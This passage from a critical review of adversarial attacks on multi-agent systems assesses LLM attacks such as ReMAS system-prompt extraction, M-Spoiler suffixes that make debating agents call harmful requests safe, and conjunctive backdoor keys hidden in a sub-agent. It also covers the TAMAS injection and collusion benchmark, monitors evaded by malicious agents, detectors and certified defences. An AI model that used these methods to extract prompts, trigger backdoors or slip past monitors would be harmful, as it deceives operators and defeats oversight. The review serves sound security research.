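ReMAS is black-box during the attack but not during training. To compute the rewards, the attacker needs a practice system in which it can read the hidden instructions, see which sub-agent the coordinator called and compare the forwarded text with the original. Anyone can build such a system from open models, so this requirement is easier to meet than access to the victim.

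But the practice system closely resembled the target. GPT-4o wrote the system prompts for both, and every sub-agent in both had the same instruction to refuse. Only the system prompts in the test were new. The second attacker model had trained on all 600 original attack prompts, including those the researchers later used in the test. The test therefore doesn't show how well ReMAS would work against an operator who writes instructions in a different style.

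The differences between sub-agents are also uncertain, because the test used only two system prompts for each type. The search agent's lower rate of 62 per cent may reflect those prompts rather than anything about search.

GPT-4o also judged whether each attempt succeeded. Its instructions were to count partial disclosures, paraphrases and translations as successes, so an 80 per cent extraction rate doesn't mean the attacker recovered the full text in 80 per cent of attempts. The paper reports no comparison of these judgements with human ones. All the victims were simulated systems running on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their only defence was the instruction to refuse. Jia and colleagues leave advanced defences to future work.

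### Knowing one agent and simulating the rest

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied attacks on agents that debate a question until they agree or take a vote. In their attack, M-Spoiler, the attacker can compute gradients on one agent's model but has no information about the other agents. The attack is therefore white-box for one agent and black-box for the rest, which the paper calls grey-box.

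In the main task, the agents decide whether a request is harmful or safe. The attacker adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the group classify it as safe. The baseline attack optimises the string against the known agent alone. This may make that agent give the wrong answer at first, but it often changes its answer when another agent disagrees.

M-Spoiler optimises the string during a simulated debate. The known agent argues with a copy of itself instructed to disagree, and another copy selects the most stubborn of several replies. The string has to keep the known agent to its wrong answer despite these replies. The table shows how often two agents both called a harmful request safe when the known agent ran on Qwen2. The third column gives results without selecting replies.

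| Second agent | Baseline | Simulated opponent only | Full M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 73% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | 26% | 52% | 58% |
| Mistral | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Guanaco | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| Vicuna | 7% | 14% | 8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the simulated opponent, and selecting the replies adds little. But which model the second agent uses matters far more than the method. Simulating a debate with a copy of the known agent works well against Llama 3 but hardly helps against Vicuna.

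It's not clear that the known agent persuades the second one. The paper's formula for a fully known system gives the altered request to every agent. If the second agent also reads the string in these tests, the string may mislead it directly. Giving the string only to the known agent and the original request to the other would test this.

Liu and colleagues also report that the attack works better when the attacker has more information. However, they paired Llama 3 with Vicuna or Guanaco when the attacker had no information, and Qwen2 with Llama 2 or Llama 3 when it had partial information. Vicuna and Guanaco were the most resistant partners in the table, so the choice of agents may explain the difference.

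The attack weakens as the group grows. In a group of 101, with one known agent and 100 copies of Llama 3, a single misled agent has little effect on the majority. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability works against strings of this kind, but not against a variant of the attack that produces more natural text. A coordinator that paraphrases requests would probably make the strings ineffective too, but the debating agents were tested without one.

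### Two pieces that look harmless

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that combines a key, which the attacker places in the user's request, with a hidden template, which is text in the instructions of one compromised sub-agent. The attack is designed to trigger harmful behaviour only when the key reaches that agent.

Suppose that one of two lifting robots has hidden instructions to read clock times in a different time zone. These instructions could pass for an ordinary setting, and a request to lift the crate at 10:00 also looks harmless, but together they make one robot lift an hour before the other. A filter that checks the request and the instructions separately may find nothing wrong with either.

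The attacker must be able to write the user's request and tamper with one sub-agent, which may be possible if an outside company supplies it. The attacker can't change any model's weights, the agent that divides up the request or the routing mechanism. An attacker who controls a sub-agent's instructions could cause harm without a key, but the key lets the sub-agent behave normally until the attacker wants it to act.

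The experiments use an abstract router instead of a real coordinator. If part of a request concerns the user's account and contains the key, the chance that the router sends it to the compromised agent is

P = α + ρ, up to a maximum of 1

where α is the agent's normal chance of receiving account requests and ρ is the extra pull of the key. If α is 0.2 and the hidden template works on 90 per cent of the requests that arrive, the attack succeeds 18 per cent of the time with ρ = 0, 54 per cent with ρ = 0.4 and 90 per cent with ρ = 0.8. Arif and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5-mini, where success rose from 22 to 51 and then 73 per cent at these values of ρ. With only one of the two pieces present, it never exceeded 5 per cent.

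Much of this increase follows from the formula. The attack's optimiser treats ρ as a variable the attacker chooses, although the threat model rules out changes to the router. The paper's justification is that certain wording may influence where a real router sends a request. ReMAS makes this more plausible, since its requests reached the intended sub-agent almost every time, but the conjunctive attack would still need to be tested with a real coordinator to show what value of ρ an attacker can achieve.

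In at least one arrangement of the agents, the fully optimised template activated without the key in 40 per cent of runs with Gemma-2B and 50 per cent with Mistral-7B. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that false activations stayed near zero. False activations would also make an operator more likely to notice the compromised agent. "Activation" means only that this agent printed a reserved marker, so the experiments show that it reacted to the key but not that it could do any particular harm.

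Safety classifiers that check individual messages detected many of the unoptimised attacks but far fewer of the optimised ones. Restricting each agent's tools and giving it only the text it needs reduced the attacks' success rate, but not to zero. A monitor that tracks a request through the system and records which instructions it is combined with would be more likely to detect attacks, but it would need access to every sub-agent, including those run by outside companies.

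### Perception, communication and reasoning

An attacker has more places to intervene in systems that handle images as well as text. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, presents HAM3, a framework that divides attacks into three layers. Perception attacks change the picture or the question. Communication attacks change messages, shared memory, system prompts or the links between agents. Reasoning attacks change the intermediate steps an agent writes before it answers.

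The test system answered questions about pictures using a master agent, six specialised sub-agents and 13 tools. The success rate covers only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table shows some of the results for ReAct, a method in which agents alternate between reasoning and using tools.

| Attack | Layer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change picture and question together | Perception | 60.8% | 43.2% |
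| Make agents wait for one another in a loop | Communication | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| Replace real tools with false ones | Reasoning | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| Insert false reasoning steps | Reasoning | 78.3% | 65.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attacks on the reasoning layer are consistently the most effective. Inserting false reasoning steps was the strongest of the ten attacks in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning method. False tools did more damage in three of the other combinations, and waiting loops did more in the remaining two. False reasoning steps often beat false tools by less than two points.

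The paper doesn't separately state what the attacker can access, and attacks on different layers require very different access. Anyone who submits a question can change the picture and the text, but editing shared memory, a system prompt or an agent's reasoning requires write access inside the system. An attacker with that access bypasses the earlier stages, so it's unsurprising that altered reasoning does more damage than an altered picture. The comparison shows which parts of the system most need protection from an intruder, but not that reasoning is the weakest point for an outsider.

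Some of the perception attacks also change the task, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. In one published example, the original question is what animal a woman is riding, and the correct answer is an elephant. The altered question is what colour her horse is, and the system answers that it is brown.

### The TAMAS benchmark

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) compares six kinds of attack under the same conditions. Its benchmark contains 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each field has a team of four agents with different jobs. The agents have 211 simulated tools in total, some of which simulate harmful actions. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the models' parameters.

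The researchers tested ten models in three kinds of team built with the AutoGen software. In the first, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step. In the second, agents take turns in a fixed order (round robin). In the third, each agent chooses which agent goes next (swarm). The table shows the success rate of each attack, averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Orchestrator | Round robin | Swarm |
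|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Adds a harmful instruction to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | Adds a false claim of authority to the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | Places an instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent return false or useless results | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | Makes two agents give conflicting answers | 10% | 23% | 14% |
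| Colluding agents | Makes two agents pursue a harmful goal together | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The two attacks that need only a changed request are among the most successful, which is worrying because any user can write a request. But for direct injection, the benchmark also adds the harmful tool that the instruction names. An outsider could add that tool only if the system accepted tools from outside.

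The agents almost never refused, so the low success rates for colluding agents don't mean that the systems recognised the attack. Most runs ended with the attack incomplete. An attack counted as a success only if both agents used their harmful tools. In a separate count, at least one of them did so in 10 to 48 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the AutoGen team. The two sets of figures are not fully consistent. With Llama-3.1-8B in the round-robin team, both agents reportedly succeeded in 34 per cent of runs, but at least one did in only 20 per cent.

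Kavathekar and colleagues also tested seven of the models in CrewAI, another software framework, and found higher average safety scores, which reward refusals and penalise harmful behaviour. They suggest that CrewAI is safer because it assigns tasks to agents in advance. But much of the difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored between 14 and 32 in AutoGen and between 77 and 91 in CrewAI. With an orchestrator, the other six models averaged 30.9 in AutoGen and 30.5 in CrewAI. These six scored higher in CrewAI only in teams that worked in a fixed order, averaging 26.7 compared with 21.3 in AutoGen. Llama's results still show that the same model can behave very differently in different frameworks.

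A team can also get a high safety score by doing very little. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the highest safety score of any model in the round-robin team, 54, but it called only 17 per cent of the tools it needed on harmless tasks. For this reason, TAMAS has an additional score that combines safety and usefulness and is low if either is low.

GPT-4o judged some of the outcomes. On 140 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, its F1 score against their labels was 100 per cent for both kinds of injection, but 80 per cent for Byzantine agents and 75 per cent for contradicting agents. The figures for the last two attacks are therefore less certain. The main comparison also doesn't include a single agent working on the same tasks, so it can't show whether dividing the work among agents makes a system easier or harder to attack.

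### Access and models

The five papers give the attacker very different kinds of access:

| Work | What the attacker knows or reads | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| ReMAS, by Jia and colleagues | Target's name or function, final responses; full view of a practice system during training | The user's request |
| M-Spoiler, by Liu and colleagues | One agent's weights, nothing about the others | The text that the agents discuss |
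| Conjunctive attack, by Arif and colleagues | No weights; uses an assumed model of the router | The user's request and one sub-agent's hidden template |
| HAM3, by Zhou and colleagues | Not stated | Inputs, messages, links, memory, system prompts, tools or reasoning steps, depending on the attack |
| TAMAS, by Kavathekar and colleagues | Agents' roles and tools, no parameters | Requests, tool outputs, tools or agents' system prompts, depending on the attack |

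Only ReMAS has a target behind a coordinator and needs no more than an outsider's access during the attack. Its extraction rate can't be compared with the 78.3 per cent for HAM3's strongest attack, because that attack writes directly into an agent's reasoning.

None of the five papers tests a leading model released in 2026, so it is unknown how today's strongest models would respond to these attacks. The newest model attacked is GPT-5-mini, in the conjunctive attack, and most of the others are open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results also show no clear trend to extrapolate from. GPT-4o resisted HAM3's attacks better than a small model did when both used ReAct, but M-Spoiler succeeded 89.58 per cent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In TAMAS, with an orchestrator, indirect injection succeeded 16 per cent of the time against closed models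 and 39 per cent against open ones, while attacks through the user's request worked about equally well on both.

### What carries over from reinforcement learning

The use of substitutes carries over most directly. In ReMAS, the attacker practises on a system it has built, and in M-Spoiler, on copies of the agent it knows. AdapAM's proxy agents follow the same principle, but they imitate the victim from recordings, which neither of the other attacks tries to do. Jia and colleagues also measured how well their attack transferred to other models, and they separated reaching the target from succeeding against it. AdapAM's evaluation has no comparable intermediate measure.

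ReMAS treats fixed victims as part of the attacker's environment, as Gleave and colleagues did in two-player games. Each ReMAS attempt is a single request, so the learning problem is simpler in one respect than in AdapAM and AMI, which have to plan a sequence of actions whose effects build up.

Target selection in these attacks is only roughly analogous to that in AdapAM. ReMAS has a fixed target, and the coordinator decides whether the request reaches it. In the conjunctive attack, the attacker chooses which part of the request carries the key, but the compromised agent stays the same. None of the five attacks includes a way to learn which agent would be most damaging to reach. An attacker could try to learn this from the system's final responses, but if a coordinator combines several agents' work, it would be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

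Agents can influence one another in both kinds of system, and this influence is as hard to demonstrate with language models as with robots. TAMAS counts a Byzantine attack as successful if the team fails its task, but as with AMI, the team may fail only because it has lost a member's help. Running the same tasks with one silent agent would test this. In HAM3, more than half of the errors from perception attacks involved several agents giving the same or consistent wrong answers. These mistakes could have spread from one agent to another, but agents that all receive the same altered picture can also make the same mistake independently.

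These experiments have no real counterpart to the perturbation budget. HAM3 measures how well an altered picture matches its altered question, but not how far either has moved from the original. ReMAS doesn't limit how suspicious a request may look, so its success rate doesn't show how many requests would get past an operator reading the logs. Liu and colleagues note that people can easily see that the misled agent's arguments are unconvincing, even when other language models accept them.

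## What an attack result shows about robustness

To call a team robust is to claim that no attack allowed by the threat model and its budget can make the team lose more than a stated amount. One successful attack disproves this claim, but a failed attack shows only that the team withstood that particular attack. For example, at a budget of 0.10, one of the four sign combinations fools the lifting robot. A tester who picks a combination at random three times, with repeats allowed, will miss this weakness 42 per cent of the time (0.75³).

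The step from a result in a simulator to a verdict on a working system rests on four premises:

- Somebody could obtain the access that the attacker has in the test.
- The attack does more damage than random noise with the same budget.
- The simulator resembles the place where the team will work.
- The attack is close to the strongest one that this access allows.

A successful attack reveals a weakness even if a stronger attack was possible, because the stronger one would only do more harm. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if stronger attacks would also have failed. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the team still has a weakness that an ordinary sensor fault could expose, but the result is no evidence that the attacker's method or knowledge made any difference.

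### Noise with the same budget

Andam and colleagues compared their attacks with a demanding baseline, the most damaging of five kinds of random noise at each budget. One kind changes gradually and drifts towards +ε, so it eventually resembles a constant false shift. Separate results for this noise would help show whether Hadamard's fixed patterns work because they persist, but the paper reports only the most damaging noise result at each budget.

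Chen and colleagues' noise baseline, MASafe, alters every agent and makes larger changes than AdapAM, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of AdapAM's choice of victim and action. A baseline that added noise of AdapAM's size to one agent per step would show how much that choice contributes to the attack's effect.

Teams also fail without an attacker. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding starting positions that lead to such failures. It compares the agents' highest Q-values, which estimate their return. Because the agents share a reward, if one estimate is 100 and the other is 20, at least one is wrong, and the method selects that starting position for a full test. In most configurations, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search did. The method requires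 the agents' Q-values, so it suits developers who test their own systems.

### How strong the attack is

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* describes a failed attack that gave false reassurance. A simulated walking robot trained with a defensive method called WocaR had learned to keep its body low. An earlier black-box attack could not make it fall or slow down, even with access to the rewards from the robot's training. Zheng and colleagues' attack made the robot lean forward and fall without using those rewards. Across four single-agent tasks, it reduced the performance of WocaR policies by 34 to 54 per cent. The researchers also found that a defence could stop one version of their attack but fail against another.

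A team that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, grouped by whether they affect observations, actions or the environment. Robustness to one kind predicted robustness to others in the same group better than it did to those in other groups. Results also differed between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to the whole team. But the study used a larger disturbance budget for one agent (0.2) than for the whole team (0.1), which may explain part of that difference.

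### Reward, win rate and episode length

Win rate can't distinguish between attacks that make a team lose every game. Chen and colleagues compared attacks on the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, and three of them reduced the win rate to zero. Only the team rewards, 9.02 for AdapAM and 9.36 and 10.34 for the other two, show that the teams lost by different margins. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in two of their environments, where the built-in failure condition occurred in every episode they recorded.

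Reward measures performance by degree, but percentage changes in it can be meaningless. AdapAM nearly doubled the size of the negative return in one particle task and quadrupled it in the other, but adding 1,000 points to every episode's return would change both ratios without changing the agents' behavior.

Gross and colleagues avoid this by deriving a failure threshold from the team's undisturbed episodes. One version sets the threshold at μ − kσ, where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation and k sets how severe a drop must be to count as a failure. With an average of 18, a standard deviation of 2 and k = 2, an episode fails if its return is below 14. The other version uses a low quantile of the undisturbed returns. If the threshold marks the worst 5 per cent of normal episodes as failures and 30 per cent fail under attack, the attack accounts for 25 percentage points of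 the failure rate. The quantile version allows comparisons between tasks because every team starts from the same failure rate.

Andam and colleagues argue that episode length deserves more attention because an attacker with little access is more likely to delay a team than to stop it, and delays use up energy and computation. They measured how Misalign affected episode length in ten foraging tasks. The table gives the percentage change for six of them.

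| Grid and what agents see | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, everything | 5.9 | 75.9 | 193.2 | 285.8 |
| 8 × 8, everything, cooperative | 10.6 | 188.6 | 226.8 | 226.8 |
| 8 × 8, two squares, cooperative | 9.6 | 152.5 | 170.9 | 170.9 |
| 8 × 8, two squares | 5.2 | 44.3 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| 8 × 8, one square | 1.3 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 × 10, one square | −5.7 | 7.9 | 16.6 | 22.9 |

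The largest increase, 285.8 per cent, occurred at the largest budget. Across all ten tasks, episodes lengthened by an average of 126 per cent at that budget and 10 per cent at a budget of 0.1.

Three rows show the same increase at 0.5 and 0.75, probably because every episode had reached its time limit. If the study used the game's standard limit of 50 steps, these teams normally finished in about 15, 18 and 29 steps. Once every episode reaches the limit, the percentage increase depends on how fast the team was before the attack. A team that sees only one square may normally need about 45 steps, so an increase of 12 per cent could mean that it no longer finishes. The share of episodes that reach the limit would be easier to interpret.

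In some tasks, attacks with small budgets appeared to shorten episodes, by as much as 9.7 per cent. This may be chance, but it is hard to tell because the length figures come without margins of error or a noise comparison. Episode length also has to be reported alongside success, because a short StarCraft battle may be a quick victory or a quick defeat.

These measures don't show whether a team recovers once an attack stops. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* calls this ability resilience and measures it by starting a new episode from the state the disturbance left the team in, then letting the team act undisturbed. After a brief attack on the lifting robots, for example, the test would start with the crate already tilted. Some teams in the study recovered well from bad positions but failed under a continuing disturbance, while others did the opposite. Resilience matters most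 to an operator who can stop an attack early.

Any of these figures can also vary by chance, and AdapAM's results come without confidence intervals. A team that wins 9 per cent of its games in the long run will lose every game in a run of 32 about one time in 20. Andam and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals for returns over 50 episodes. These capture variation between episodes but not between teams trained in the same way, which might react differently to the attack.

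### How detectable the attack is

Chen and colleagues also claim that AdapAM is harder to notice than other attacks. As evidence, they report the largest change to any feature and an anomaly detector's score. The table gives the range of each measure across their eight environments.

| Attack | Agents affected per step | Largest feature change | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | One, chosen at each step | 0.10–0.19 | 0.36–0.71 |
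| Lin | One, fixed | 0.15–0.23 | 0.61–0.79 |
| AMCA | Selected agents | 0.20–0.29 | 0.57–0.76 |
| AMI | One, fixed, through its actions | – | 0.65–0.81 |
| MASafe | All | 0.31–0.40 | 0.82–0.92 |

AdapAM makes the smallest changes, but the experimenter sets the size of a noise attack. A lower setting would have made MASafe less conspicuous and probably less damaging. A fair comparison would hold either size or damage constant and compare the attacks on the other.

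The detector predicts which actions the agents are likely to take in the current state and flags unlikely ones. It therefore tests whether the attacked agents behave strangely, but it doesn't test whether anyone could spot the false readings.

F1 combines two properties of a detector. Precision P is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall R is the share of attacked cases that it catches. Then

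F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. But an alarm that always sounds can also score well, because it catches every attack and its precision equals the share of cases that are attacked:

| Share of cases attacked | F1 of an alarm that always sounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Chen and colleagues don't state what share of the cases were attacks. If half were, the detector scored lower against AdapAM in six of the eight environments than a detector that flags every case would. If a tenth were, even its lowest score, 0.36, was twice what flagging every case would achieve.

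It is also unclear whether a "case" is a whole episode, a time step or one agent at one time step, which could affect the comparison with MASafe. If each agent counts separately, MASafe attacks every case and AdapAM attacks one in 27 on the largest map, so a detector that flagged every case would score 1 against MASafe and 0.07 against AdapAM. On the same map, the actual detector scored 0.36 against AdapAM, 0.62 against Lin and 0.65 against AMI. These three attacks each affect one agent per step, so unequal shares of attacked cases can't explain the differences between their scores. This makes the comparison with Lin and AMI better evidence for AdapAM's stealth than the comparison with MASafe.

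Detectors with the same F1 score can also perform very differently. A detector that catches 40 per cent of attacks with no false alarms scores 0.57, and so does one that catches two-thirds of attacks but is right in only half of its alarms. An operator could act on every alarm from the first detector, but if half of all cases are attacks, the second detector's alarms carry no information.

*BARD-MARL* (2026), which looks for compromised agents among traffic-light controllers, evaluates its detector by precision, recall, F1 and AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, regardless of how many agents are compromised.

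### Teams hardened with ROMANCE

Chen and colleagues also attacked teams that had trained with ROMANCE, a method for making cooperative teams more robust. As *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, ROMANCE generates a population of attackers during training. It favours attackers that reduce the team's return and differ from one another, and it uses an evolutionary procedure to search for new kinds of attack. Variety matters because a team that trains against a single attacker may learn to resist only that one.

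The table gives team rewards for ordinary and hardened teams. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Environment | No attack, ordinary | No attack, hardened | AdapAM, ordinary | AdapAM, hardened | MASafe, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | 20 | 19.06 | 9.02 | 9.12 | 10.79 |
| SMAC 8m | 20 | 19.28 | 9.57 | 9.80 | 11.63 |
| SMAC bane_vs_bane | 20 | 18.79 | 13.21 | 13.73 | 13.05 |
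| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 | 18.55 | 13.87 | 14.33 | 13.36 |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 | 4.89 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 5.43 | 5.06 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.19 |

On the 8m map, AdapAM still cut the hardened team's reward from 19.28 to 9.80 and its win rate from 94 per cent to zero. The paper claims that AdapAM had the strongest effect on hardened teams in all cases, but MASafe did more damage on the two largest maps, bane_vs_bane and 27m_vs_30m, by less than one point of reward on each.

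Without an attack, the hardened teams' win rates were 2 to 10 percentage points lower than the ordinary teams'. Hardening also helped little against AdapAM. It raised the teams' reward by about half a point at most on the StarCraft maps and slightly lowered it in football.

Hardening also did little against the other attacks, changing the win rate under MASafe, AMCA, AMI and Lin by no more than five points in either direction on the four StarCraft maps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AdapAM overcomes a defence that works against other attacks. The training may have been too short, or the attackers used in training may have differed too much from those in the test. Chen and colleagues don't say whether ROMANCE's attackers altered observations or actions, and robustness to one need not carry over to the other. A useful control would be an attack that beats ordinary teams but not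 hardened ones.

### Training against attacks

ROMANCE is an example of adversarial training, which makes attack testing part of training. An attacker interferes while the team learns, and the team adjusts its policy to earn a high return despite the interference.

The meaning of "robust" depends on the attacker. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) creates several baselines by training QMIX teams under different attacks. In one, a randomly chosen agent has a 30 per cent chance of having to take a random legal action. In another, a gradient attack perturbs one agent's observation at each time step. Both teams count as robust baselines, though they learned to cope with different problems. The paper also compares its method with ERNIE, which discourages a policy from changing its output sharply when its observation changes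 slightly.

Bui and colleagues report that, in two-player games, victims retrained against their adversaries became substantially more resilient to adversaries produced by several algorithms. But the attack by Zheng and colleagues also succeeded against adversarially trained agents, so a defence needs testing with attackers trained against the defended policy. An old attack may fail only because it exploits a habit the victim no longer has.

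Comparisons of defences also depend on ordinary training settings. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* reports that tuning these settings alone raised robustness by 34.78 per cent on average. The same settings improved the robustness of teams trained with ERNIE by 65.83 per cent, so one defence could appear better than another because it was better tuned. Sharing one set of weights tended to reduce robustness when agents had different roles, though the study recommends it for teams of identical agents.

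These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each task, the researchers chose the settings with the best combined score for performance, robustness and resilience, then reported improvement on the same three measures. They also used those measures to decide which version of a team to save during training. Reserving one kind of attack for the final test would give a fairer estimate.

### Detecting compromised agents

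A detector may help an operator decide when to intervene, but it doesn't make the team's policy more robust. After a run ends, the detector in *BARD-MARL* uses each traffic-light controller's observations, actions and rewards to give it a suspicion score, then returns a list of suspects. The tested attacks include controllers stuck on one action and groups that coordinate their actions. The list could help an operator exclude a bad controller from the next run, but it comes too late to prevent damage in the completed one.

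A detector may score well only because the attackers in the test were unprepared for it. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) includes a harder test, in which malicious language-model agents know about the monitoring system. With agents running on GPT-4o, the monitor identified malicious agents in 81 to 82 per cent of cases. Nearly one in five attacks therefore escaped detection, although the paper concludes that only a few do.

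### Certified bounds

A failed attack can't prove that all attacks would fail, but a certificate can, within limits. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a method called randomised smoothing to teams trained with QMIX and VDN. For each agent, it works as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, and record the action the policy chooses each time.
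2. Make the most frequent choice the agent's action. This defines a new, "smoothed" policy.
3. From the recorded choices, estimate a lower limit p_A on the probability of that action and an upper limit p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Compute the certified radius, R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A change to the observation cannot alter the smoothed policy's action if the L2 norm of the change is at most R. Because the probabilities are estimated from samples, this guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

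With noise of σ = 0.1, the lifting robot chooses "lift" 89.4 per cent of the time and "wait" otherwise. The certified radius is 0.05 × (1.25 + 1.25) = 0.125. An attacker with a budget of 0.08 can change both features by 0.08, a change with an L2 norm of 0.113, so the certificate rules out every attack with that budget. A budget of 0.10 allows a change with an L2 norm of 0.141, which is beyond the radius, and projected gradient descent succeeded at that budget.

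The guarantee weakens as observations include more features. With 96 features, a radius of 0.125 covers a change of only 0.013 to every feature at once.

Certifying a team takes many certificates, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. A team of eight needs 480 certificates for an episode of 60 steps, and if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 38 per cent. Mu and colleagues use a procedure that limits the expected share of wrong certificates and accounts for how much each agent matters to the team's reward. It drops agents that fail their test and reports the smallest radius among the rest, so readers need to know which agents the bound covers. A tree search then finds a lower limit on the team's reward. The experiments used teams of two and four agents, far smaller than the largest StarCraft teams.

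Smoothing can also make a policy perform worse. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that the return a certificate guarantees for a single agent is significantly lower than the agent's return without noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) found that smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent for all five training methods it compared. It therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy and using the certificate only to check that the policy reacts smoothly to small changes. This is a reasonable compromise, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the policy the agents run.

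A certificate of this kind also covers only bounded changes to observations, so it gives no guarantee against an adversarial policy such as AMI.

### Physical and deployed systems

AdapAM, Misalign and Hadamard have been demonstrated only in simulation. Two physical experiments provide more direct evidence, though neither involved a team in everyday use. Li and colleagues' arena test supports the claim that an attacker trained in a simulator can influence real teammates. Pan and colleagues' test of a printed patch shows that a black-box perturbation can work outside a simulator, but the target was a single robot.

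Two other kinds of test are closer to deployment than most simulations. The strategy that defeated superhuman Go programs was tested on the programs themselves rather than on a simulation of them, but Go is a two-player game. In TAMAS, Kavathekar and colleagues attacked real language models that used simulated tools.

The four environments that *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* describes as "real-world" are simulators too. Two model physical robots, and the other two use data from road traffic and power grids. They are more realistic than StarCraft, but the study doesn't test attacks on working robots, junctions or grids.

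A simulator can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be in practice. Real sensors have delays and faults that might spoil a precise perturbation, and an operator might step in. But a real team may already be performing poorly under conditions that were absent from its training, so a smaller disturbance could be enough to disrupt it. Repeating an attack with different masses, speeds and sensor delays would show how far its success depends on one set of simulator settings. The same study similarly samples 50 sets of conditions and reports the worst result, but it treats changed conditions and attacks as separate disturbances.

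### What to report

The gaps in the published tests suggest a checklist for reporting a black-box attack:

1. State what the attacker knows, reads and changes, separately for preparation and for the attack itself. Include the number of agents within reach as well as the number altered at each step.
2. Give the budget together with the scale of each feature, the norm and the share of time steps under attack. For text, say which messages the attacker can edit and by how much.
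3. Compare the attack with several kinds of random noise that affect the same agents, at the same moments and with the same budget. Give the failure rate without any disturbance too.
4. Run a white-box attack with the same budget and the same choice of victims.
5. If the attack uses a substitute, report how often it chooses the same action as the target and how often perturbations transfer. If a coordinator stands in the way, report routing success separately.
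6. Remove the parts of the attack one at a time, including the choice of victim and the choice of target action.
7. Report task success, a graded measure of harm, completion time with any time limit, and recovery after the attack stops.
8. State the number of episodes, of separately trained teams and of training runs for the attacker, with confidence intervals.
9. For a detector, say what it observes, what counts as one case and what share of cases are attacks. Give precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, and include attackers who know about the detector.
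10. For a defended team, report performance without an attack and include an attack that the defence is known to stop. Let the main attacker train again after the defence is in place.
11. Name the simulator and its settings, or the exact language models and the method of judging their answers, and say whether any part of the test used physical equipment or a live service.
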